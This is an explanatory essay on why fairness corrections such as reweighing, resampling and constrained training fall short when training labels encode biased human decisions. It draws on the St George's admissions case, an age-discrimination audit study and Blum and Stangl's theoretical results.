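# Why re-weighting, re-sampling and other fairness corrections fall short when bias comes from human decisions

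## How human decisions become training data, and what fairness methods change

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how prediction systems come to treat groups of people unequally and what their makers can do about it. Many of these systems learn from records of past cases. Each record describes one person and includes an outcome, such as whether they were interviewed, hired or granted a loan. Training a model means finding rules that reproduce the outcome from the rest of the record, so that an institution can apply the rules to people it has not yet judged. When the recorded outcomes are human decisions, the rules reproduce those decisions, including any prejudice in them. Researchers have devised dozens of corrections, most of which give some records more weight than others, add a fairness condition to the training, or adjust the finished model's decisions. How well they work depends a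 good deal on how the records became biased.

An early and well-documented case is from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the first sift of applications. He wanted to save time and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, to remove inconsistencies in how staff judged applicants. He studied how the assessors chose, wrote rules that imitated them, and adjusted the rules until, in 1979, the program's gradings matched the selection panel's 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. Only about a quarter of applicants got an interview, and roughly 70 per cent of those interviewed got an offer, so the first sift decided the outcome for most applicants.

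The program inferred race from surname and place of birth, since the application form did not ask about it. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission found that a non-European name alone could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and that women lost three points on average. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (archived by the AI Incident Database), reports that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later a minister told Parliament in a written answer that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *St George's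 medical school*, 1988).

The *BMJ* editorial stressed that Franglen's rules added no new prejudice and were "merely reflecting" what the selectors already did. Franglen had fitted the rules by hand, without a modern learning algorithm, but the test of success was agreement with past decisions, as it still is in machine learning. The school took 90 to 95 per cent agreement as proof that the program could replace its selectors. If the selectors marked women down, a program that did not would have scored worse on that test. When an internal review noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that they came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The rules did come from that data, which is why they reproduced the selectors' prejudice.

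St George's also had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster. According to the editorial, such percentages mean little without knowing the make-up of the applicants, which nobody knew because the application form had no question about racial origin. The Commission therefore recommended adding one. Most of the corrections described below also require knowing who belongs to which group in order to even out the groups' treatment.

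### What can be wrong with the record

In machine learning, the values in the outcome column are called *labels*. The *recorded label* is the outcome written in the file, which at St George's was the panel's grading. The *deserved label* is the outcome that an unbiased decision would have given. If the panel turned down an applicant because of a surname when the applicant's grades merited an interview, the recorded label is "refuse" and the deserved label is "interview". The file contains only recorded labels. St George's did not record the gradings that fairer selectors would have awarded, and institutions rarely do.

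*Label bias* is a systematic gap between recorded and deserved labels that differs between groups, as when a panel rejects women it would have accepted had they been men. An assessor who occasionally ticks the wrong box adds random errors, which tend to cancel out over thousands of records. A preference for men remains in the data as a pattern, and training consists of finding patterns. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) makes this distinction and cites earlier work in which models were robust to random label errors but sensitive to group-specific ones, even at modest scales. Both kinds of error can occur together. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) treats the recorded label as a distorted copy of an unobserved fair one. In its loan example, any applicant's label may be wrong at random, and applicants from the sensitive group may also be denied a loan they deserved because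 of prejudice.

*Selection bias* concerns which people are in the data. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Even if it records every repayment correctly, its data can mislead because the refused applicants are missing. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates two versions of it. The outcome may exist for everyone but be hidden for those refused, or it may never occur, as with repayment of a loan that was not granted. The paper also shows that when a fairness measure depends on the outcome, the gap between groups among accepted people is a poor guide to the gap in the whole population.

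A *proxy* is a feature that reveals a sensitive attribute, such as sex, age or ethnicity, where unequal treatment is a concern. Surname and birthplace served as proxies for race at St George's. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) points out that years of experience reveal a candidate's age in hiring, and the survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) lists working hours and university faculty among the proxies for gender. *Proxy* can also mean a measured outcome used in place of the outcome of interest. For example, a hospital that wants to predict which patients need care may train its model on what each patient's care has cost, but patients with poor access to doctors have low costs however ill they are.

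Deleting the sensitive column seldom solves the problem, because other columns act as proxies for it. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) trained decision trees on four public datasets, with and without the sensitive attribute, and compared how often each tree gave the favourable outcome to the two groups. On a US census file, where the task was to predict high income, the gap between men and women was 16.5 percentage points with sex in the data and 16.7 without it. On American crime data, deletion reduced the gap between communities from 40.1 points to 38.1. Deletion helped more on the Dutch census, where the gap fell from 34.9 points to 17.9 but was still sizeable.

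These faults do unequal damage. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, took seven datasets, five of tables and two of medical images, and spoiled the training portions on purpose. To imitate underrepresentation, a common form of selection bias, they removed members of the disadvantaged group, in some runs all of them. To imitate label bias they switched favourable labels in that group to unfavourable ones. They set the strength of the label bias with a single number:

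f = P(recorded label unfavourable | deserved label favourable, disadvantaged group)

At f = 0 the labels are unchanged, and at f = 1 every member of the group who deserved the favourable outcome is labelled with the unfavourable one. The researchers left the test data unaltered so they could measure each fault's effect on the finished model. Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than the literature had supposed, and label bias combined with strong proxies was far more harmful. The design treats the original labels as the deserved ones, although some of the datasets, such as the one on re-offending, have biases of their own. The comparison between the injected faults is still informative, and it suggests that collecting more records about women will do little for an employer whose existing records about women are wrong.

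### Measuring unfairness, and against which labels

Suppose that a panel considers 100 men and 100 women, and accepts 50 of the men and 30 of the women. *Statistical parity*, which some authors call demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable outcomes across groups. In symbols, with Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | woman)

The panel misses parity by 20 percentage points. The formula ignores what anybody deserved, which makes it easy to compute from any file but the wrong target where groups really do differ. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of breast cancer, which is far more common in women than in men, so a screening model that flagged both sexes equally often would be a bad one.

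Other measures compare decisions with labels. The *true positive rate* is the share of people with a favourable label to whom the system also gives the favourable decision. The *false positive rate* is the share of people with an unfavourable label to whom the system gives the favourable decision all the same. The survey by Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, writes them as fractions, where TP, FP, TN and FN count true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives:

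true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

*Equalised odds* holds when both rates are the same in every group. If Y is the label, the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | man, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The result of a fairness check depends on which label is used as Y. Suppose the panel judged all the men correctly, 50 of the women deserved acceptance, and the 30 women it accepted were among those 50. In Ceccon and colleagues' notation, f is 20/50, or 0.4. A model that copies the panel perfectly has a true positive rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero for both men and women when measured against the recorded labels, so it satisfies equalised odds. Measured against the deserved labels, its true positive rate is 100 per cent for men but 60 per cent for women. An auditor who had only the recorded data would see no sign of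 this bias except the failure of statistical parity, which could equally well reflect a real difference between the two groups of applicants.

### Three places to intervene

Surveys sort fairness corrections into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, according to when they act. Both Waller and colleagues, who reviewed 33 methods in 2023, and Caton and Haas use this division.

*Pre-processing* takes the training data, including the recorded labels and each person's sensitive attribute, and changes it before a model is trained. It may change how much each record counts, how many copies of it there are, which features remain or, in the most intrusive versions, the labels themselves. The learning algorithm is unchanged, so an employer can train any kind of model on the repaired data, but the method doesn't directly control what the model learns from it. The hope, as Kamiran and Calders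 put it, is that a model trained on data without discrimination will probably discriminate less.

*In-processing* acts during training and requires a training procedure that the developer can modify. Ordinary training searches for the model with the fewest errors. In-processing adds a penalty or constraint for unfairness, so the search has to balance accuracy and fairness. It is the only family of methods that optimises the two together, but a customer who has bought a finished system cannot use it. It leaves the training records unchanged, and it normally counts an error when the model's output disagrees with the recorded label.

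*Post-processing* uses a trained model's outputs and each person's sensitive attribute to change scores, thresholds or final decisions, for instance by setting a lower pass mark for one group. It leaves the data and the model unchanged, so an organisation can apply it to a system whose workings it cannot inspect. However, group membership usually enters openly into the decision about each individual. Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid this because a decision-maker may have to answer in court for using the attribute, and because they saw a contradiction in consulting a person's sex to make sure that sex does not matter. Their own methods use the attribute only in training.

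The standard input to the three families of fairness methods doesn't include the decision each person deserved. Some methods aim at statistical parity, which can be checked without labels. Those that aim at equal error rates count errors against whatever labels the dataset contains.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders's *reweighing* is a widely used pre-processing method, and simple enough to work through by hand. It begins with a question about independence. If sex had made no difference to the panel, the share of applicants who are both female and accepted would equal the share who are female multiplied by the share who are accepted. The weight of a record is that expected share divided by the actual one:

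weight(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1. Half of the 200 applicants in the panel's file are women, and the panel accepted 80 people, or 40 per cent. Under independence, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of all applicants. They actually make up 30 out of 200, or 0.15, so their weight is 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.33. The other three weights are calculated in the same way.

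| Records | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted men | 50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Refused men | 50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 60 |
| Accepted women | 30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 40 |
| Refused women | 70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 60 |

Each group now has a weighted 40 acceptances and 60 refusals, so the 20-point gap has gone. The overall acceptance rate is still 40 per cent. Kamiran and Calders kept it fixed deliberately, because they had in mind a bank with a limited number of loans or a university with a limited number of places. But the imagined panel should have accepted 50 people from each group. Reweighing removes the disparity by raising women's acceptances from 30 to 40, halfway to the correct figure, and lowering men's from 50, which was already correct, to 40.

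Most learning methods train a model by minimising the total penalty for its errors across all records, and the weights multiply each record's penalty. Predicting refusal for a woman who was accepted now adds 1.33 to the total instead of 1, while predicting acceptance for a woman who was refused adds only 0.86. The rules with the lowest total penalty therefore shift towards accepting women. The method works with any model that can use such weights, which is the only requirement *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on fairness methods, gives for the choice of model.

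For one common model the effect has an exact form. Logistic regression predicts the logarithm of the odds of a favourable outcome, where the odds are p / (1 − p) for a probability p, and *logit* is the name for that logarithm. If the model has group membership among its inputs, Ionescu and colleagues show, reweighing adds the same amount to the prediction for everybody in a group:

shift = logit P(favourable) − logit P(favourable | group)

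The identity holds in large samples, provided the model has the right form and is trained without the penalties that developers often add to keep a model simple. With the panel's figures, the correction multiplies every woman's odds of acceptance by about 1.56 and every man's by about 0.67. A woman's chance of 40 per cent under the uncorrected model rises to 51 per cent, and a man's chance of 55 per cent falls to 45. Both cross the usual cut-off of 50 per cent. Every woman gets the same multiplier, whether the panel undervalued her type of application or judged it correctly.

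The formula uses only four counts, which do not show why the gap exists. Kamiran and Calders describe different situations in which the method might apply. In one, an employment bureau's records show companies favouring white men for board positions, so the labels are wrong. In another, a bank cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage, so it uses ethnicity, which correlates with such help. The labels are right in that case, but using ethnicity is still illegal. A file with 50 acceptances among the men and 30 among the women gets the same four weights in either case.

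Ionescu and colleagues measured the effect of reweighing when the labels are right and the groups really differ. They simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of several conditions. In one, a minority making up a fifth of the population had a medical condition more often than the majority, 13.5 per cent against 10. The model missed 30.7 per cent of the minority's true cases without reweighing and 36.8 per cent with it, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. The difference between the two groups' miss rates shrank from about 10 percentage points to 2, but roughly three-quarters of that reduction came from the rise in the minority's miss rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only the gap and the accuracy, as developers normally would, would not have seen the harm. The minority's miss rate rose under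 all six types of model they tried.

The harm fell on the minority because the formula shifts each group toward the overall rate, which is close to the larger group's own rate. The larger group therefore moves very little, while the smaller one moves a lot. When the group with more cases was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2 points.

The same paper explains how reweighing could instead help. Mothers from ethnic minorities in the United States are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression, so medical records may undercount their cases. A group with a high true rate would then appear to have a low one. Reweighing raises the group's predicted risk, which may partly correct for the undercount. Ionescu and colleagues did not test this, since they simulated only accurate labels. Determining which of the two situations applies requires evidence from outside the dataset.

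Accuracy figures also need care. On the census data, one of Kamiran and Calders's sampling methods cut a decision tree's gap between men and women from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1 to 84.3 per cent. They measured accuracy against the original labels. Where those labels are biased, some of the lost accuracy may mean the correction is working, since a fair model would not reproduce the bias. Kamiran and Calders conceded that insisting on accuracy is debatable in such cases. They kept to it because any alternative would require assumptions about which records were mislabelled, which would favour methods that made the same ones. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but an institution that wants to know whether it now treats women fairly still needs those assumptions, or evidence to replace them.

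### Resampling

Some learning methods cannot use weights. *Resampling* produces the same balance by changing the number of records in each subgroup. The *fairmodels* (2021) software, a toolkit for detecting and reducing bias, multiplies each subgroup's weight by its size to get a target number, then duplicates or omits records until the subgroup reaches it. For the panel, the targets are the weighted numbers in the table. The software removes the records of 10 of the 50 accepted men and 10 of the 70 refused women, then adds 10 duplicates each from the records of refused men and accepted women. The new file has 40 acceptances and 60 refusals for each sex, and an ordinary learning method can train on it without weights.

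The two sampling methods differ in how they choose which records to copy and which to drop. *Uniform sampling* picks them at random within each subgroup. *Preferential sampling* first trains a separate model to score how likely each person is to get the favourable outcome, then copies or drops the borderline cases. Kamiran and Calders reason that prejudice is most likely to have changed close decisions. That is plausible for a panel that used sex to break ties, but less so where the bias was larger. At St George's, an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name. The scoring model is trained on the same recorded labels, so an applicant whom the panel marked down heavily may not score as borderline.

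Even where the assumption holds, preferential sampling deletes close refusals instead of changing them to acceptances. It drops the 10 refused women with the highest scores, who by the method's own reasoning are the most likely victims of the panel's bias. This is a real gain because it removes some misleading examples from the file, but the 10 acceptances it adds are copies of the records of women the panel had already accepted.

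Reweighing has the same limit, because the training data still list a wrongly refused woman as refused, and her record only counts for less. In the imagined file, 20 of the 70 refused women deserved a place. All 70 records get a weight of 0.86, whether or not the refusal was right, and all of the added weight on acceptance goes to the 30 women who got in. If the panel had tended to turn down good candidates who had taken a career break, the model would still train on few accepted women with career breaks, however heavily the acceptances were weighted.

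## Hiring callbacks: resampling tested against measured age discrimination

An employer's records do not show which refusals were wrong, so we cannot use them to determine whether resampling has made a hiring model fair. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem in *The Illusion of Fairness* by training models on the results of an *audit study*, a field experiment in which researchers apply for real jobs on behalf of invented people. The researchers write the applications, so they know how the groups compare before any employer sees them.

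### What the audit measured

Neumark, Burn and Button published the audit in 2019, and Button is also an author of the newer study. They sent 40,208 résumés from invented applicants to 13,371 openings in 11 US cities, for jobs in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security. The applicants were aged 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66. Each opening received résumés showing comparable skill and experience from applicants of different ages, and the researchers recorded which got callbacks. The callback rate was 18 per cent lower for the middle group than for the youngest, and 35 per cent lower for the oldest. Sariola and colleagues merged the two upper groups into one "older" group. In their data, 2,505 of 13,401 younger applicants (19 per cent) and 3,587 of 25,532 older applicants (14 per cent) got a callback.

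In the audit, the researchers assigned skills at random, so the two groups were equally qualified on average, and an employer who ignored age would have called both back at about the same rate. The whole gap of 4.6 percentage points therefore measures label bias, whereas in ordinary applications part of it might reflect real differences in skill.

The audit does not show which applicants lost a callback because of their age, or how many callbacks a fair employer would have made. The two callback rates would match if about 410 callbacks moved from younger to older applicants, or if nearly 1,200 more older applicants got a callback and nobody lost one. In the notation of Ceccon and colleagues, f would be about 0.10 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, assuming that older applicants deserved every callback they received. Sariola and colleagues used the first case, which keeps the total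 number of callbacks fixed.

### How wrong labels distort an error gap

The study imagines a firm that automates its callbacks by learning from these decisions. Sariola and colleagues trained two kinds of model. One was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (50 in this case), and the other was a neural network. Both used the applicant's age group along with features such as gender, location, education and typing speed. Each model ranked applicants it had not seen in training, and the top 16 per cent got a callback, to match the employers' overall rate. The measure of unfairness was

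gap = false positive rate of younger applicants − false positive rate of older applicants

A false positive here is a callback for an applicant whose label is a refusal. Sariola and colleagues interpret a positive gap as discrimination against older applicants, because it means undeserving younger applicants get callbacks more often than undeserving older ones.

A small invented example shows how much this measure depends on the labels. Employers have refused 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and the model calls back 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones. Now suppose employers gave 20 other younger applicants undeserved callbacks, and the model called back 15 of those as well. Suppose also that employers were wrong to refuse 20 of the 100 older applicants, and the model called back 15 of those 20.

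| Group and labels | Should be refused | Of these, model calls back | False positive rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, recorded labels | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | |
| Older, recorded labels | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Younger, corrected labels | 120 | 45 | 0.375 | |
| Older, corrected labels | 80 | 5 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |

The model's decisions are the same throughout, but correcting 40 labels triples the gap.

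Some of that increase, though, came from good decisions. The older group's rate fell so far because the model had called back 15 people whom employers had wrongly refused. If the model had turned down all 20 of the wrongly refused, the older group's rate would have been 20/80, or 0.25, and the gap only 0.125. The measure does not count people who deserved a callback and did not get one. The true positive rate does, and Ceccon and colleagues found that label bias hurt the disadvantaged group most on that measure.

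Work on images gives firmer evidence that biased labels can mislead an evaluator, because researchers there can start with good labels and corrupt them on purpose. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, models outlined part of a picture and were scored on how much their outline overlapped the labelled one. On celebrity photographs, raising the level of label corruption from 50 to 75 per cent reduced the gap between groups from 11.4 points to 10.0 when measured against the corrupted labels, but increased it from 5.5 points to 17.0 when measured against the clean ones. The measured gap can also be larger than the true one, as it was when the corrupted outlines were too large. A developer who adjusts a model until the measured gap closes may therefore be widening the real one.

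### Repairing the labels

To get closer to the deserved labels, Sariola and colleagues estimated how much age had changed each applicant's chance of a callback. They trained a random forest on the audit data, then had it make two predictions for each person. One used the person's real age group. The other was for a "virtual twin", identical in every feature except the age group. The difference is the estimated individual effect:

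effect = predicted chance if younger − predicted chance if older

If the forest gives somebody a 24 per cent chance as a younger applicant and 15 per cent as an older one, the effect is 9 percentage points.

The repair then changes labels in pairs. Each round changes one younger applicant's callback to a refusal, choosing the one with the largest effect, and one older applicant's refusal to a callback. This continues until the callback rates are equal. On the whole file, it would take about 410 rounds and change 820 labels, or 2 per cent of the total. The stopping point comes from the audit, since with ordinary hiring data nobody would know what the two rates ought to be.

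The resampling method in the comparison also aims at equal rates, but it only deletes randomly chosen refused older applicants from the training data. On the whole file, it would have to delete about 6,300 of the 21,945. It does not change the remaining labels.

### What happened to the gap

These are the results for the random forest:

| Training data | Labels used in the test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
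| Untreated | Recorded | 0.038 |
| Resampled | Recorded | −0.031 |
| Resampled | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 0.017 |

Measured on the repaired labels, the random forest still favours younger applicants after resampling, with a gap of 0.042. A developer with only the recorded labels would conclude that resampling had removed this discrimination and even slightly favoured older applicants. Repairing the training labels as well cuts the gap by 60 per cent, to 0.017. The neural network's gap after resampling, also measured on repaired labels, is 0.095, more than twice the forest's. This is the "≈ 10%" disparity reported in the study's abstract.

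The first and third rows use different labels, so comparing them does not show that resampling achieved nothing. Settling that would require judging an untreated model on repaired labels, which the study does not include. On recorded labels, resampling moved the gap by 0.069 in older applicants' favour. If it moved the gap by a similar amount on repaired labels, the untreated forest's gap there would have been about 0.11, and resampling would have removed more than half of it. Resampling would then have helped, but less than the results on recorded labels suggest.

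Sariola and colleagues repeated the experiment with more discrimination in the data. They deleted older applicants who had got callbacks until the difference in callback rates was 10 points, about double the original. The resampled forest's gap was then −0.038 on recorded labels and 0.133 on repaired ones. Training on repaired labels reduced the second gap to 0.049. It also lowered AUC by about 2.1 points, compared with about one point in the main experiment. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random applicant with a callback above a random one without.

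The researchers also reintroduced selection bias to imitate data from an ordinary hiring process. In the audit, Spanish was equally common at all ages, and applicants who listed it got more callbacks. The researchers dropped older applicants with Spanish and younger ones without it, until 90 per cent of the younger group and 10 per cent of the older group had it. After resampling, the forest's gap was −0.08 on recorded labels and 0.145 on repaired ones, and the neural network's was −0.11 and 0.27. An auditor would find discrimination against younger applicants using the recorded labels, but much stronger discrimination against older applicants using the repaired ones. Even the models trained on repaired labels favoured younger applicants in this extreme case.

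In this last run, if Spanish is useful in the job, the younger applicants in the altered file are better qualified on average, and a fair employer would call back more of them. The repair still forces the two callback rates to be equal, although the altered file no longer has the randomisation that justified doing so. Sariola (2025), in *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*, describes a related test in which one group was better qualified by design, and popular corrections that equalise outcomes began to create discrimination. The same objection applies to a label repair that stops at equal rates, so the 0.27 is a doubtful estimate of the true disparity.

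### How good are the repaired labels?

Even in the main experiment, the repaired labels are estimates. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true measure of applicant quality and that the repair may introduce biases of its own. The audit is strong evidence about the average effect of age, but the repair depends on a model to estimate which applicants age affected, and the models predicted poorly. The forest's AUC was about 0.58 and the neural network's 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. Their accuracies were 77.6 and 78.3 per cent, while a model that rejected everyone would have scored 84. Sariola and colleagues call these accuracies reasonable because other fairness papers report similar ones. They are probably low because Neumark, Burn and Button deliberately made the résumés alike, which left the models few differences to learn from. The labels also come from thousands of employers,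 whereas a real firm's model would learn from the decisions of its own staff.

The repair's stated aim is to change the labels that discrimination most probably affected. Among refused older applicants, those are the labels of the people whom being younger would have helped most, but the published algorithm selects the people it would have helped least. The same line appears in the longer 2025 version of *The Illusion of Fairness*, and if the program follows it, half of the label changes went to the wrong people. That version also lists the models' inputs, which include a résumé type with values such as young, middle and old. If the repair used the same inputs, a virtual twin with a younger age group would still have an "old" résumé, and the estimated effect of age could be too small.

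The test also gives the favoured method an advantage. Sariola and colleagues repaired the training and test sets separately but with the same procedure, so a model trained on repaired labels learns the procedure's quirks and is then tested against labels that share them. *False Confidence* (2026) examines a similar problem with medical images of the neck. When the test labels came from a near-copy of the model under test, differences between groups looked smaller but became statistically significant, because the labels had lost some of their noise. The paper recommends reporting results against expert labels, which the hiring data lack.

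The size of the reported change is hard to explain as well. To close a gap of 4.6 points in callback rates, the repair changes the labels of about 3 per cent of the younger group and 1.6 per cent of the older group. The effect on the false positive gap is greatest if the model had called back every one of those people. Since about 84 per cent of each group has a refusal label after the repair, the most the gap could move is

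(0.030 + 0.016) / 0.84 ≈ 0.055

The reported change, from −0.031 to 0.042, is 0.073. In the run with doubled discrimination, the reported change of 0.171 exceeds the limit of about 0.11. Either the repair changed more labels than the published procedure implies, or the two evaluations differed in something besides the labels. The sign could still reverse within the limit, but only if the model had called back well over half of the people whose labels changed, compared with 16 per cent of applicants overall.

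Comparing callback rates is a simpler check that needs no repaired labels. The age groups in the audit were equally qualified on average, so a model that ignores age should call back both at the same rate. Sariola and colleagues report gaps in error rates instead. Among applicants whom employers had refused, who make up 84 per cent of the file, the resampled forest called back older people more often, by 3.1 points. It therefore probably called back older applicants at a higher rate overall, which is hard to reconcile with the finding from the repaired labels that it still discriminated against them. There is good evidence, supported by the image experiments, that a fairness score can change with the choice of labels, but much weaker evidence that the resampled forest still discriminated against older people.

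### Employers without an audit

Few institutions have audit data about their own decisions. Sariola calls this a central challenge and plans to look for a substitute in bail hearings, where judges often have one to three minutes to set a bond. Some defendants later ask for a review, and a change in the amount could be a rough sign that the first decision was wrong. Hiring records seldom contain anything like a second decision on the same applicant.

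An employer can, however, audit the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 large language models pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name, and had them decide on callbacks for real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Later models showed either no clear gap or a gap favoring Black names, of up to 3.01 points. The test uses no outcome labels, so past prejudice cannot distort the result. Testing for age would be harder, because a convincing older applicant needs a longer work history, so the two résumés can't be otherwise identical. The audit also does not show which training labels are wrong, but it costs little to run, and employers may soon have legal reasons to run one. In June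 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

An evaluator who has only the recorded labels can still work out how wrong they would have to be to overturn a result. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for tools that predict reoffending, where the labels are arrests and may be a distorted record of who committed offences. On two real datasets, they found that even small biases in the labels could call the conclusions of a fairness analysis into question. The method considers a range of possible datasets instead of a single repaired one, but someone has to decide how wide the range should be. Fawkes, Fishman and colleagues (2024),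 in *The Fragility of Fairness*, reproduced the analysis under different assumptions and warned that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security.

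## Mathematical repair: when re-weighting or constraints can recover fair decisions

A sensitivity analysis requires someone to decide how wrong the labels might be. Some researchers instead begin by assuming exactly how prejudice changed the labels, then prove which corrections would undo the change. Their proofs are the strongest argument for computational repair because they show that, under the right conditions, an algorithm with only the biased records makes the same decisions it would have made with the deserved labels.

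### Training under a constraint

Constrained training, the main form of in-processing, minimises errors on the training records subject to a fairness condition. One popular condition is *equal opportunity*, which relaxes equalised odds by requiring true positive rates to match across groups but letting false positive rates differ.

Nobody can check every permitted model, so much of the software turns the condition into a price. It minimises

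errors + λ × gap

where the gap is the difference between the groups' rates, and λ, a *Lagrange multiplier*, sets how many extra errors the procedure will accept to narrow it. The procedure raises λ while the gap is too wide, and keeps training until the condition holds.

The fairness gap is hard to minimise because most small changes to a model alter no decisions, so the gap stays the same until one more change suddenly alters a decision. Methods that improve a model step by step therefore need a smooth substitute for the gap, and a model can satisfy the substitute without satisfying the fairness condition itself. Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, used such a method as a baseline and found that it often settled on degenerate solutions unless they relaxed the condition. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, used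 a different technique that returns a randomised model, so two identical applicants can get different decisions.

A fairness constraint limits the choice of models, so accuracy on the training records can only fall or stay the same. Much of the literature therefore assumes that making decisions fairer reduces accuracy, although *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites projects that improved both, some of them by accounting for bias in the data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gave a theoretical reason to expect this. If the records are wrong, the model that matches them best may be a bad one, and a fairness constraint can rule it out.

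### A constraint that makes decisions more accurate

Blum and Stangl imagine two groups, here men and women as in the panel from the first section, one of which suffers from the bias. Each group has a best possible model, and the two models accept equal shares of their groups. The features don't fully determine who deserves acceptance, so even these models are wrong about a fraction e of people, with the errors spread evenly. A fraction 1 − e of the applicants they accept therefore deserve acceptance, as do a fraction e of those they refuse.

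The men's records are correct, but bias enters the women's records in one of three ways. Qualified women may be missing from the file at random. The panel may refuse a fraction f of the qualified women, again at random. Or both may happen, and unqualified women may be missing too.

Ordinary training copes with mild label bias and then fails abruptly, because the model predicts the more common label for each type of applicant. With the panel's f of 0.4 and an e of 0.1, 90 per cent of the women whom the best model would accept deserve it, and the panel accepted 54 per cent of all the women in that group. Because this is a majority, the trained model accepts them all. If e is 0.2, the panel accepted only 48 per cent of the group, and the model with the fewest recorded errors refuses every woman.

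Equal opportunity prevents this collapse. A model that refuses every woman has a true positive rate of zero for women, so the constraint would force it to refuse every man too. Accepting the promising women adds far fewer errors than that. The constraint also works despite the bad labels. When the panel refuses qualified women at random, the 30 it accepts are a random sample of the 50 who deserved it, so a model's true positive rate is the same in both groups, apart from chance variation. The perfect copy of the panel from the first section looked fair on the recorded labels but not on the deserved ones. Such a copy is impossible here because, when refusals are random, no feature separates the 20 wrongly refused women from the 30 accepted ones.

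Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, training under equal opportunity recovers the best model whenever two inequalities hold. Let r be the share of women among applicants, and let k₊ and k₋ be the fractions of qualified and unqualified women who stay in the file:

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)k₊(1 − 2f) − e k₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)k₋ − e k₊(1 − 2f)] > 0

If the first fails, the constrained search prefers to refuse everybody, and if the second fails it prefers to accept everybody. When nobody is missing, k₊ and k₋ are both 1, the second inequality always holds, and the first becomes

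1 − 2e > 2rf(1 − e)

A small r helps because the larger group's correct records then dominate. If women are at most a third of applicants and e is below a quarter, the constraint works for any f below 1, even if the panel refused nearly every qualified woman.

Re-weighting can do better still. Blum and Stangl's version differs from Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, which moves both sexes to the overall rate of 40 per cent. It leaves the men alone and multiplies the weight of accepted women until their share matches the men's. For the panel, the factor is 2.33, which turns 30 acceptances into 70 to balance the 70 refusals. With half the applicants women, and half of each sex deserving a place, the model gives these limits for the panel:

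| Training method | Recovers the best decisions if e is below |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 |
| Reweighing, both sexes to 40 per cent | 0.35 |
| Equal opportunity constraint | 0.375 |
| Re-weighting women to the men's 50 per cent | 0.50 |

In Blum and Stangl's model, even plain reweighing repairs the bias, and it tolerates twice as much uncertainty about applicants as ordinary training does.

Re-weighting fails when the two kinds of bias combine, as in this version of Blum and Stangl's example. Suppose 240 women apply and 60 are qualified, the same proportion as among the men. Two-thirds of the unqualified women are missing from the file, which leaves 60, and the panel refuses 30 of the qualified women. The file then has 30 acceptances among 120 women, a quarter, as for the men, so a method that compares acceptance rates has nothing to correct. But half of the qualified women were refused,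 and one more wrongful refusal would make the trained model refuse them all. The equal opportunity constraint still recovers the right decisions here.

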